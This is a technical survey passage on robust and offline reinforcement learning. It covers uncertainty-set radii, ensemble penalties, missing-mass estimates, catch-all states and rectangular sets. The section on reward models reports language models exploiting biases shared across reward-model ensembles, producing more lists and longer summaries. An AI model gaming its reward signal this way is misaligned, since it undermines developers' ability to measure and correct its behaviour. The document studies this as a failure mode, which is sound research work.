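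The loss of return can be larger than the excess of visits. At the nominal p = 0.05, always running fast gives 6.90 discounted visits to the working state. If p is really 0.3, the flow into that state supports only 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 6.90 = 5.34 visits, so the constraint is violated by 1.55 visits. The return falls by 4.19, from 6.90 to 2.70. Each unsupported visit lowers the return by the state's real value, 2.70, because the later visits that would have followed it are also lost, and 1.55 × 2.70 gives the total loss of 4.19.

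The same reasoning gives a general bound on the return, for rewards that are never negative:

return under P ≥ τ − distance(P, P̂) × Σ k(s) V(s),

where V(s) is the policy's real value from state s under P. Since V(s) can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), a small violation can still mean a large loss when the horizon is long. Nor does the program cap k(s). It makes the weighted sum as small as the target allows, and Ruan and colleagues prove that with the highest feasible target the method simply returns the optimal policy for the estimated kernel. All the robustness comes from asking for less.

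In the RiverSwim test, each method planned with the true kernel, and its policy was then run in 1,000 environments with altered kernels. The last column below is the predicted return plus the reported median difference.

| Method | Predicted return | Median return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing, target 90% of optimum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing, target 80% of optimum | 46.9 | 53.0 |
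| Robust MDP, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust MDP, radius 0.6 | 27.2 | 54.2 |

Ruan and colleagues emphasize that their method predicts much higher returns than robust MDPs do, and that its policies usually still achieve them. This helps anyone who has to plan around the prediction. But the median return achieved was slightly higher for the robust MDP, by a little over 1.

In a second comparison, the altered kernels were much further from the original. Robust satisficing still met most of its predictions, while the robust methods fell short of theirs in nearly half to most cases. The robust methods had radii of only 0.05 and 0.1, chosen because their predictions at those radii were close to the returns obtained. Smaller radii give higher predictions, so some of the difference probably reflects the lower target of robust satisficing. The clearest evidence that robust satisficing produces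 better policies comes from another test, with kernels estimated from small samples, where it usually had the best average and the best results in the worst 10% to 30% of runs.

### Tests outside the training range

Many experiments on robustness keep the true environment within the uncertainty set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* tests an agent that crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, using a model that is wrong near the holes. The paper sets the radius equal to the model's actual error, so the true kernel lies exactly on the edge of the set. As the error rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the robust planner's average return falls from 0.177 to 0.118, and an ordinary planner's falls from 0.172 to 0.080. Robust planning helps here, but its radius was set using the true size of the model's error.

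*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) tests policies outside their training range. Its method, RAPO, trains a policy on simulators with varied physical parameters and gives more weight to those in which the policy does badly. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged walker trains with its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal, and is tested from 0.5 to 1.5. Outside the training range, the performance of a policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, collapses, while RAPO's declines only modestly. The decline is not always steady, since RAPO did better with inertia at 0.5 than at 0.6, which is closer to the training range. This fits the shortfall identity, in which distance limits how large the loss can be but doesn't determine it.

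The second experiment uses a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a cable. Training covers loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The test doubles both limits and the range of random forces on the aircraft.

| Method | Tracking error in range (cm) | Tracking error out of range (cm) | Crashes out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with randomized parameters | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
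| EPOpt, trained on its worst runs | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL, trained against an adversary | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes methods that crash often look more accurate than they are. Kim and Sreenath say that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, so a method with no recorded crashes could still have a true crash rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

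These results are encouraging, but RAPO's formal guarantee does not explain them. The theory behind it uses Kullback–Leibler balls, and the walker's simulator is deterministic. A walker with half the normal mass moves to a next state that has zero probability under the training simulators, so its environment lies outside a ball of any radius. The walker stays upright there because of something the policy learned in training, and only a test can show how far from the training conditions that keeps working.

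## How sets built from data come out too small

Kim and Sreenath deliberately put the walker with half its normal mass outside its uncertainty set. A set can also exclude the true environment when the environment hasn't changed, if the designer computes the set from data and it comes out too small.

### Choosing the radius

The standard radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true mean. In the form that Petrik and Russell use, the radius for a state-action pair is

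√[ (2/n) × log(S × A × 2^S / δ) ]

Here n is the number of times the pair appears in the log, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability of a miss. The distance is twice the total variation, so it cannot exceed 2.

With 20 states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.64 at n = 100 and 0.20 at n = 1,000. With ten or fewer observations, the radius exceeds 2, so the set contains every possible distribution.

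Even a radius of 0.64 is very cautious. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step in 19 working states and never reaches the twentieth, a broken state worth nothing, in the logged data. A radius of 0.64 lets the adversary move 32% of the probability to the broken state at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the worst-case value from 10 to 2.57. With 1,000 observations per pair, the worst-case value is still only 5.23. Much of the width comes from the term 2^S, which appears because the inequality has to hold for every grouping of the next states at once. Petrik and Russell point out that the total amount of data must therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of states.

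A Bayesian credible radius is usually smaller than a Hoeffding radius. The designer draws many kernels from the posterior and sets the radius so that only the permitted share of them lies farther from the average kernel. For the machine's log of 100 fast steps with five breakages, the Hoeffding ball reaches p = 0.22, while the credible ball, with a flat prior and the same δ, reaches only 0.12. Both agents run the machine slowly, because running fast is better only when p is below 0.11. With 200 steps and ten breakages, the credible ball reaches about 0.10 and the Bayesian agent switches to running fast. The Hoeffding agent would need about 770 steps at the same breakage rate to switch. If p really is 0.05, running fast is worth 6.90 and running slowly is worth 5.

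Many designers use neither formula and treat the amount of caution as a setting to tune. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) searched over such settings automatically and obtained much better benchmark scores than the hand-tuned methods of the time. But a radius chosen for its score has no confidence level, and its success in the environments used for tuning doesn't show that it will work in another.

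### What a small set buys

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, compared the returns that different sets could guarantee on RiverSwim, with 100 observations for each state and action:

| Set | Guarantee at 50% confidence | Guarantee at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 498 | 490 |
| Hoeffding, weighted | 1,392 | 655 |
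| Bayesian | 8,198 | 2,278 |
| Bayesian, weighted | 30,015 | 21,591 |

Several other sets also gave exactly 490, which suggests that this is the lowest return the problem allows and that those sets were too wide to rule anything out.

The weighted sets keep the same confidence level but change shape. They count a shift of probability as larger when it involves states with unusually high or low values, so they allow only smaller shifts of this kind. This is efficient if the statistics are right, but if they are wrong, the set is narrowest in the direction where an error does the most harm.

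These figures are predicted returns, and a lower prediction does not always mean a worse policy. On RiverSwim, doubling the radius of the uncertainty set lowered the predicted return of Ruan and colleagues' robust agent but did not change the median return it earned. A wider set reduces actual performance only when it changes what the agent does, as it does for the machine.

Setting the radius to zero means planning with the estimated kernel alone. Ramani shows by counterexample that this loses the guarantee, because at high enough confidence levels no finite amount of data makes the estimated value a reliable bound on the real one.

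### What the confidence level takes for granted

Petrik and Russell's Hoeffding and credible sets never violated their guarantees in testing, but the tests satisfied the assumptions behind those guarantees. The observations were independent and came from one fixed source, and the credible sets used a sound prior. Real logs often violate these assumptions, so the tests don't show that the sets' extra width is unnecessary.

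Repeated visits to the same state and action give independent draws if the state records everything that matters, but often something outside the state persists from step to step. Suppose a log covers ten days of 100 fast steps each, and the machine is replaced whenever it breaks. On average, one day in five is hot. The machine breaks with probability 0.15 per step on hot days and 0.025 on other days, so the long-run average is 0.05.

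Steps on the same day share the same weather, so their outcomes have a correlation ρ of about 0.053. A standard correction, the design effect, converts n observations in groups of m into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The 1,000 steps give only about as much information as 160 independent ones. An ordinary 95% interval computed from n = 1,000 extends about 0.0135 on either side of the estimate and would contain the true average only about 56% of the time.

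The Hoeffding ball for the same log extends 0.054 on either side and would contain the average more than 99% of the time. Its extra width looks wasted, but it makes up for a mistake that nobody had allowed for. A designer who trims the set until it fails exactly 5% of the time in simulation loses this protection, which is not stated in any theorem.

An uncertainty set can also be too small when the log comes from a different environment than the one in which the agent will act. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, note that historical data often come from an outdated environment. They therefore use a radius, set by the user, to cover changes in the environment and a separate penalty to cover the scarcity of data. Only the penalty should shrink as the log grows.

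If one radius does both jobs, more data can make the agent less safe. The machine's ball includes values of p up to 0.22 after 100 steps, but only up to 0.08 after 3,200. If p has since risen to 0.2, the agent with 100 steps of data runs the machine slowly and earns 5, while the agent with 3,200 steps runs it fast and earns 3.57.

### Ensembles in place of sets

These formulas require a count for every state and action, but a robot with dozens of continuous joint measurements never visits exactly the same state twice. Offline methods for such problems usually train an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task and data from different random initial weights. Where the networks' predictions disagree, the designer assumes that they are unreliable.

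Lu and colleagues describe two influential methods from 2020 that work this way. In both, the networks predict the next state with a margin of error, and the agent trains in the simulation they define. MOReL computes the largest difference between any two networks' predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, the simulation ends in a state with a very low reward. MOPO takes the largest margin of error that any network predicts and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward.

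The penalty is meant to cover the model's error, but measuring that error requires the true kernel, so both methods use a quantity they can compute instead.

Models trained on the same data can easily make the same error. Five networks trained on a log from the wrong machine might all estimate p to be between 0.04 and 0.06. If the real p is 0.3, each is wrong by about 0.25, even though they differ from each other by at most 0.02. In the worst case over the five networks, running fast earns 6.49, but it actually earns 2.70.

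Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the algebra for ensembles that score text, and it applies to any average of estimates. Write each member's error as c + u, where c is common to all members and u is its own, independent of the rest. With J members,

- the variance of the average's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

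The second expression does not include the shared error c. Afrin and Shihab prove that c cannot be recovered from the members' outputs, because adding the same amount to the truth and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the outputs unchanged. Determining c requires an outside measurement or an extra assumption.

Adding members to an ensemble helps less when their errors are correlated. The design effect applies to them too, so five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members with that correlation is equivalent to more than two.

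### How well disagreement tracks error

Lu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between several penalties and a model's real errors. A correlation of 1 means a larger penalty always goes with a larger error, and 0 means no relation. On data collected by other policies in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, MOReL's penalty scored 0.79 and the ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.82.

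They then built a harder test by training policies in the learned model with no penalty, keeping those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replaying their steps in the real simulator. The correlations fell to 0.58 and 0.61, but hardly changed on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The harder test matters more because a policy trained in a flawed model tends to exploit the model's flaws.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a sharper drop for models that predict image features, from a correlation of 0.678 on behaviour close to the training data to 0.027 when the actions were random.

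A penalty can rank errors perfectly and still give little protection if it is too small, for example if it is always a tenth of the error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the published ensemble of RWM-U, a system for training a four-legged robot in a learned simulator. Over 100 simulated steps, the ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from a correctly scaled Gaussian. To reach 68%, the standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at 100 steps.

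Singh traces part of the shortfall to the ensemble, whose five members share 89% of their parameters and all receive the same averaged prediction at each step, so the differences between them cannot build up as the errors do. When each member followed its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. Singh trained no policy, so how the shortfall would affect the robot is unknown. The evidence is also weaker than 10,000 rows of data would suggest, because they contain only 20 separate stretches of 400 steps.

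One remedy is to rescale the spread using errors on held-out data. *UNIQ* (2026) does this for an ensemble that estimates values, because the scale of the spread varies from task to task. When Singh rescaled RWM-U's spread separately for each forecast length, the one-standard-deviation range contained about the right share of errors. At 100 steps, however, the two-standard-deviation range contained only 84% of errors instead of 95%, so large errors, which matter most for safety, were still more common than the spread implied. Rescaling also assumes that future errors will resemble the held-out ones, so it again relies on the premise that the data come from a single fixed source.

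Disagreement between models can fall even as their prediction error rises. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. Prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal.

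Khan and Šiljak conclude that disagreement between the networks detects unfamiliar inputs, so it misses a slippery floor that looks like any other floor. The block's motion would have revealed the difference, but the networks made little use of it. Removing it from their input changed their one-step errors by a few percent at most. More varied starting points would not help networks that all neglect the same evidence. A reward penalty based on disagreement would have shrunk just as the model became less reliable, although the experiment covers only one task and the three networks had relatively little training.

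### Reward models that share errors

Ensembles have failed in the same way in language model training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Averaging several reward models is an obvious defence against this.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this defence with networks that are small by current standards. They pretrained five copies of each network from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. They used the largest reward models to choose among candidate summaries, and used a still larger one to compare each chosen summary with the original system's. The chosen summary was judged better 85.3% of the time with a single reward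 model, 87.3% with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs.

But even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some biases that the language model could exploit. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the language model far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

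Later theory supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when ensemble members share a bias, adding members makes the policy converge to the one that is best for the biased average reward. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overestimate when a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. Their bound grows as √(2v log K), where v measures how widely the ensemble's averaged error varies. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that term by 73%, and adding ensemble members does not remove the shared error from v.

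### A penalty that guarded against a different error

Ensemble-based penalties have done well on benchmarks, but this doesn't necessarily show that they cover the model's errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which made the model's errors, and therefore every such penalty, zero. Performance collapsed on most tasks, although removing the errors should have improved it. The table gives scores for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

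| Task and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

This happens because these methods simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from states in the dataset, to stop model errors from building up. Some states can be reached only on the last of those steps. The agent uses their values to update the values of earlier states, but it never simulates an action from them, so it never corrects their values. The policy comes to favor whichever of these states are valued too highly, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states and grows.

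In a small test environment, the failure disappeared when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for only these edge-of-reach states, about 0.4% of the states sampled. RAVL trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, which mostly affects states on which the estimates were not trained.

The old penalties worked because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Sims and colleagues accept that model errors may matter more on other tasks, since the models for these benchmarks are very accurate.

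With the true simulator and no penalty, the uncertainty set in effect contains only the true kernel, so containment holds. The proof of the worst-case guarantee still fails, because its first line requires W to be the exact fixed point of the Bellman operator, which it is not here. A good benchmark score therefore does not show that a penalty is large enough to cover the model's errors.

### Learning without the worst case

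Offline agents can perhaps do without pessimism if much of its benefit came from fixing another problem. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that they often can. Their agent, NEUBAY, keeps a posterior over world models, maximizes its average return across them, and adapts using what it observes after deployment. It simulates several hundred steps at a time, which Ni and colleagues found essential for controlling overestimated values once they removed pessimism. NEUBAY was competitive with leading conservative methods on two standard benchmark suites and set new records on seven datasets.

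In a simple one-step problem, the Bayesian approach does well on poor datasets where conservatism fails. A penalty for unfamiliar actions keeps an agent close to the actions in its log, which hurts performance if most of those actions were bad.

However, benchmark scores are averages, and an agent can adapt after deployment only if it survives long enough to learn. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to p = 0.02 and p = 0.3. Running the machine fast earns 5.59 on average, so a neutral agent does so. If p is 0.3, it earns 2.70, and the breakdown itself is the observation that could have led it to slow down. A pessimistic agent with both values in its set runs the machine slowly and earns 5 either way. If the posterior gives no weight to 0.3, both agents run it fast.

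## Events and states the model leaves out

A model can also omit an outcome entirely. The state "broken" may be listed while the estimated kernel gives it probability zero. Another outcome, such as a fire, may not be listed as a state. The machine may also give off a toxic gas that no state, sensor or reward reflects. A better uncertainty set can include kernels that give a listed state positive probability, but it can't add a state missing from the list.

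### Transitions with zero estimated probability

Suppose an engineer logs 100 fast steps and the machine never breaks. The observed frequency of breakage is zero, so the nominal p is 0. Shi and Chi use an uncertainty set that contains every distribution P whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal distribution P̂ is at most a chosen radius, where

KL(P ‖ P̂) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′) × log[ P(s′) / P̂(s′) ].

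If P gives breakage any positive probability, the ratio for that state has a zero denominator and the KL divergence is infinite. A KL ball of any finite radius therefore excludes every such P, and the agent's worst-case value for running fast is 10.

The log supports only the much weaker claim that p is at most about 3%, the exact 95% upper limit, because a machine with p = 0.0295 would get through 100 steps unbroken 5% of the time. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, one of the methods that *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) lists for bounding transition probabilities. If p can be anywhere up to that limit, the agent can guarantee only 7.90. If the model has 100 uncertain transitions and the designer divides the 5% chance of error evenly among them, the limit for each rises to 7.3%.

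With a discount factor of 0.9, the KL agent will probably still make the right choice. Slow running is better only if p exceeds 0.11, and a machine that fragile would almost certainly have broken while the log was being recorded. With a discount factor of 0.99, slow running is worth 50, and fast running at p = 0.02 is worth 33.6. A machine with this p has a 13% chance of surviving 100 steps. If it does, the KL agent values fast running at 100 and runs the machine fast, while an agent that used the 3% limit would run it slowly.

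KL divergence is not symmetric. In the other direction, KL(P̂ ‖ P) measures how poorly P fits the data, and for this log it equals −log(1 − p), which is finite. A ball of radius 0.03 then reaches p = 0.03, almost exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit. A designer who prefers the usual direction, KL(P ‖ P̂), can replace the zero nominal probability of breakage with a small positive number, but the radius needed depends heavily on that number. To include p = 0.0295, the ball needs a radius of 0.07 if the nominal probability is 0.001, and 0.27 if it is one in a million.

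Shi and Chi's separate penalty for scarce data is smallest when the log has missed the rare event. Up to a cap, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest positive probability in the log. That probability is 0.01 if the log has one break in 100 steps and 1 if it has none, so missing the break makes the penalty ten times smaller. Their theorem avoids this by requiring more episodes when the true probabilities are smaller, but an engineer cannot check that requirement without knowing those probabilities.

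Total variation and Wasserstein balls do allow for breakage. In a Wasserstein ball, the largest allowed breakage probability p depends on the distance the designer sets between states. With a radius of 0.3, p can be as high as 0.3 if "working" and "broken" are one unit apart, but only 0.03 if they are ten units apart.

An uncertainty set described as a "total variation" ball does not always include transitions that the nominal model rules out. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier papers on these sets defined the distance in a way that implicitly excludes such transitions. They prove that the main formula for computing the worst case holds without this restriction, so the earlier results extend to the full ball.

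### Estimating the probability of what the log missed

Petrik and Russell treated unseen next states as impossible. They took inspiration from the bounds in *PAC Optimal MDP Planning with Application to Invasive Species Management* (Taleghan, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), but that paper allows for unseen next states by putting an upper limit on their total probability, known as the missing mass. Its main application, the spread of an invasive plant called tamarisk along a river network, shows why assigning them zero probability would be wrong. In the paper's model, a seed from any stretch of river can reach any other with some small probability, so a log of ordinary length will miss many possible transitions.

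The usual estimate of the missing mass, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If an overheating, a jam and a power surge each occur once in 100 steps, and every other outcome occurs more than once, the estimate is 3%. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula as a leave-one-out test. When one observation is removed, its outcome is absent from the rest only if it occurred once, so the share of such observations estimates how often the next observation will be new.

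For the log without a break, the estimated probability of unobserved transitions is zero, so a cautious designer also needs an upper bound. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses one by McAllester and Schapire. In its worked example, 10,000 samples give 95% confidence that the unobserved transitions have a total probability below 10%. The bound is much tighter for a single fault that an engineer names in advance. If that fault never occurs in 10,000 steps, the upper limit on its probability is 0.03%. The looser bound covers all unobserved transitions, including ones nobody had thought of.

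Good and Turing's estimate assumes independent observations, but the states along a single run are not independent. Pananjady and colleagues consider a process that usually stays in its current state. If it moves with probability 0.01 per step, to any of a million equally likely states, a run of 1,000 steps visits about 11 of them. Nearly all the probability lies on states the run never visited, yet the estimate of that probability averages at most 1%. Their correction ignores observations close in time to the one being tested. It works for processes that keep returning to every state, so it doesn't cover a machine that breaks permanently. The corrected estimate also applies only to the behaviour that produced the log, so a log of a machine running slowly gives no estimate for running it fast.

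More data lowers these limits, but never to zero. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows when this matters. It is tolerable for discounted value, where a 3% limit still supports a guarantee of 7.90. But the probability that the machine eventually breaks is 0 if p is 0 and 1 if p is any larger, and no finite log is enough to distinguish these cases.

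An engineer can justify leaving a transition out of the model by knowing which transitions exist, or by assuming that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, 299 steps without a break rule out breakage with 95% confidence. The guarantee depends on the assumed minimum, since a machine that breaks with probability 0.005 per step would pass the same test 22% of the time.

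### When training never reaches the bad state

If the uncertainty set allows a transition that never happens in training, the agent has to plan for a state it has never visited. Lu, Zhong and colleagues call this the curse of support shift (a distribution's support is the set of outcomes with positive probability), and they construct a small example in which no algorithm can overcome it.

The example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with a reward of 0, and each episode lasts three steps. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. In the bad state, one action is likely to return the agent to the good state and the other is unlikely to. The environment's two versions differ only in which action is better. The uncertainty set is a total variation ball, so the worst-case kernel sends the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability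 equal to the radius.

Training data are identical in the two versions, so the agent can only guess. If the probabilities of return are 0.9 and 0.1 and the radius is 0.1, a wrong guess lowers the worst-case value by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per episode. The agent's average loss over the two versions is therefore at least 0.04 per episode, whatever it does and however many episodes it trains for. If the bad state is very rare in training rather than absent, the agent may still need exponentially many episodes to learn about it. The problem disappears if the agent can query a simulator directly at the bad state or has a dataset that covers it.

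The curse also disappears if rewards are never negative and the lowest worst-case value of any state is zero. The adversary then moves probability to a state where the agent's actions make no difference, so the agent has nothing to learn about that state. The machine satisfies this condition because a broken machine is worth nothing forever, so an agent can plan against breakage without having seen it. If an operator could repair the machine by one of two procedures, the agent would need to know which one works, and the curse would return.

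### Unlisted actions and unlisted states

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies an agent that knows its model may be incomplete. The agent has an extra action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent did not know about. If one action remains hidden, let D(t) be the probability that attempt t reveals it, given that all earlier attempts failed. Under mild assumptions, the agent can learn to act near-optimally exactly when the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite.

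In their example, D(t) = 1/(t + 1)² and the hidden action is better than the known one. The agent knows everything about the environment except what the hidden action is. The probability that t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

Suppose an agent finds an action on attempt t with probability D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², given that it has not found it before. The probability that it has still not found the action is 0.55 after ten attempts and never falls below one half, however long it searches. If D(t) were 1/(t + 1), the probability of failure after t attempts would be 1/(t + 1), which approaches zero. The same arithmetic applies when engineers test a machine for unknown faults. If each new test is much less likely than the last to find a fault, a long search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the machine has no faults.

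An action missing from the model cannot push the agent's return below the guaranteed value, because the agent's policy never uses it. If the machine has a medium speed that the agent never discovers, the agent only loses an opportunity. Missing states are more dangerous for a pessimistic agent, although Halpern and colleagues do not consider them a major problem. They reason that an agent that reaches a new state can use standard methods to decide what to do next.

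That is reasonable when the goal is a high long-run average reward. Each policy's score is its average reward from the worst starting state. If one state is a permanent machine breakdown that earns nothing, every policy scores zero, so breaking the machine on the first day counts as near-optimal. The result is therefore informative only where the agent can recover from what it discovers.

### Adding a catch-all state

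Cohen and Hutter object that robust MDPs assume approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities in every state. They argue that an agent would have to observe every failure state its policy is meant to avoid in order to get this knowledge.

The objection is too strong if taken literally. A hundred steps without a break put an upper limit on p, and the agent needs only that limit if a broken machine is worth nothing whatever the agent does. But the objection holds for failures that require the correct response, as the two repair procedures show, and for rare, severe failures. An engineer needs about 30,000 steps without a break to show that p is below one in 10,000. If p is really 0.001, a test of that length will break about 30 machines.

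A designer might account for failures that nobody has observed or named by adding one state by hand, "something else went wrong", and giving it a low value. The designer also has to let the adversary move some probability m to this state after each action, because otherwise no transition leads there and adding the state has no effect.

Treating every unlisted state as the catch-all can restore the guarantee. The proof then holds if the rest of the model is right, the real probability of reaching an unlisted state never exceeds m, and the real value from any such state is at least the catch-all's value. This is a good answer to Cohen and Hutter's point that nobody can list all the bad outcomes in a complex environment, but m and the catch-all's value are difficult to justify.

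If m is the same for every action and the catch-all is worth zero, m lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − m). At m = 0.03 and a nominal p of 0, slow running is worth 3.94 and fast running 7.87. Both values are lower than they would be without m, but fast running is still worth twice as much, as it would be for any m below 1. To change what the agent does, m has to be larger for unfamiliar actions. The designer could set m to the exact upper limit for each action, which shrinks as uneventful steps accumulate. With 10,000 uneventful steps of slow running in the log, the agent would switch to fast running after only 26 uneventful fast steps.

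With a catch-all worth 0, the trial is short if the unlisted event is a fire. With a catch-all worth −100, the agent waits about 530 steps. The designer cannot use a log to check whether −100 is low enough, because the value of an event nobody has imagined is a guess. If the designer sets it extremely low to be safe, the agent will avoid everything it has not done many thousands of times.

A catch-all state works best when designers know roughly what could go wrong. In an inventory problem, Lu, Zhong and colleagues merge all the most serious shortages into one emergency state, which is easy because the company already tracks the size of each shortage. MOReL's low-reward end state is also a catch-all, but disagreement between networks triggers it, so it fails when the networks share an error. Exploration algorithms reverse the reward. As Halpern and colleagues describe, RMAX treats any action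 the agent has not tried often enough as leading to a dummy state with the highest possible reward, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions.

A catch-all does not address the toxic gas. Because no sensor detects the gas, the log records every fast step as uneventful, and the limit on m falls as the exposure continues. If the gas has no effect on output, p can lie inside the set and the value guarantee can hold. The machine then earns at least the guaranteed amount even though the gas is poisoning the people who work beside it.

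## Rectangular sets and uncertainty shared across states

A single hidden cause, such as hot weather or a bad batch of parts, can change what happens in many states at once. The robust Bellman operator ignores such links. This never invalidates the guarantee, but it can make the guaranteed value very low. Building the links into the uncertainty set raises that value, but it makes the computation harder and may exclude the true environment if the assumed links are wrong.

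### Kinds of rectangularity

The form of rectangularity used so far, which allows a separate choice for every state-action pair, is called sa-rectangularity. These sets are called rectangular because if x can be anything from a to b and y anything from c to d, the possible pairs fill a rectangle. An s-rectangular set also allows a separate choice for each state, but the choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

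Ou and Bi explain the difference by what the adversary knows. With an sa-rectangular set, it sees the agent's action before choosing. With an s-rectangular set, it must choose first, so the agent can protect itself by acting at random. An example from Grand-Clément amounts to a panel with two buttons, one of which works. The agent can press a button every second step, and the working one earns 1 on the following step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew which button worked would get 4.74. An sa-rectangular set lets both buttons fail, so the worst-case return is 0. In an s-rectangular set, one button can work with any probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Pressing each button with equal probability then guarantees 2.37, half the maximum.

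Both kinds of set allow dynamic programming, the step-by-step computation behind the robust Bellman operator, because combining the worst choice for each state always gives a kernel in the set. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy, the adversary's problem is itself an MDP in which the action in each state is a choice of next-state probabilities. The problem would no longer be an MDP of this form if a choice in one state restricted the choices in another.

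An r-rectangular set links states through shared factors. Each factor is an unknown distribution over next states, and the next-state probabilities for every state-action pair are a known weighted average of the r factors. For example, every action might leave a machine hot or cool with known probabilities, and what happens next might depend only on which it is. The adversary chooses each factor separately. Dynamic programming still works because the weights are never negative, so making a factor worse can't help the agent in any state that uses it. This argument needs rewards that don't depend on the next state. When they do, Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with a single factor. (For an NP-hard problem, nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.)

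Mannor, Mebel and Xu, in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, allow another kind of link between states. Once the adversary has fixed the probabilities in some states, its options for the remaining states must form one of at most k possible sets. The planner can then expand the state to record which set applies, and solve the enlarged problem by dynamic programming.

### What general sets cost

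Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst case in a general uncertainty set is NP-hard. In the proof, n towns are joined by one-way roads. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in the starting town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to delay the agent's return to the start. Its choices are linked across towns because the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1. Under this condition, the agent's value cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches this bound exactly when some route visits every town once and returns to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, so finding the worst case is too. Without the condition, the worst case is easy to compute because the adversary can steer the agent into a loop that avoids the start, if there is one.

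Optimal policies may also need memory. Suppose the designer of the button panel is sure that one button always works and the other never does, so p is either 0 or 1. An agent that presses at random once and remembers the result can guarantee 4.29, while a policy that depends only on the current state still guarantees only 2.37. This set is s-rectangular, since only one state is uncertain, but it is not convex, because it leaves out mixtures of its members. Adding the mixtures lets the adversary choose p = 0.5, and memory stops helping. In a second example from Grand-Clément, two states share one unknown probability, and memory helps even though the set is convex. At a discount factor of 0.9, memory raises the guarantee from −3.33 to −2.66.

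### A loose promise and a false one

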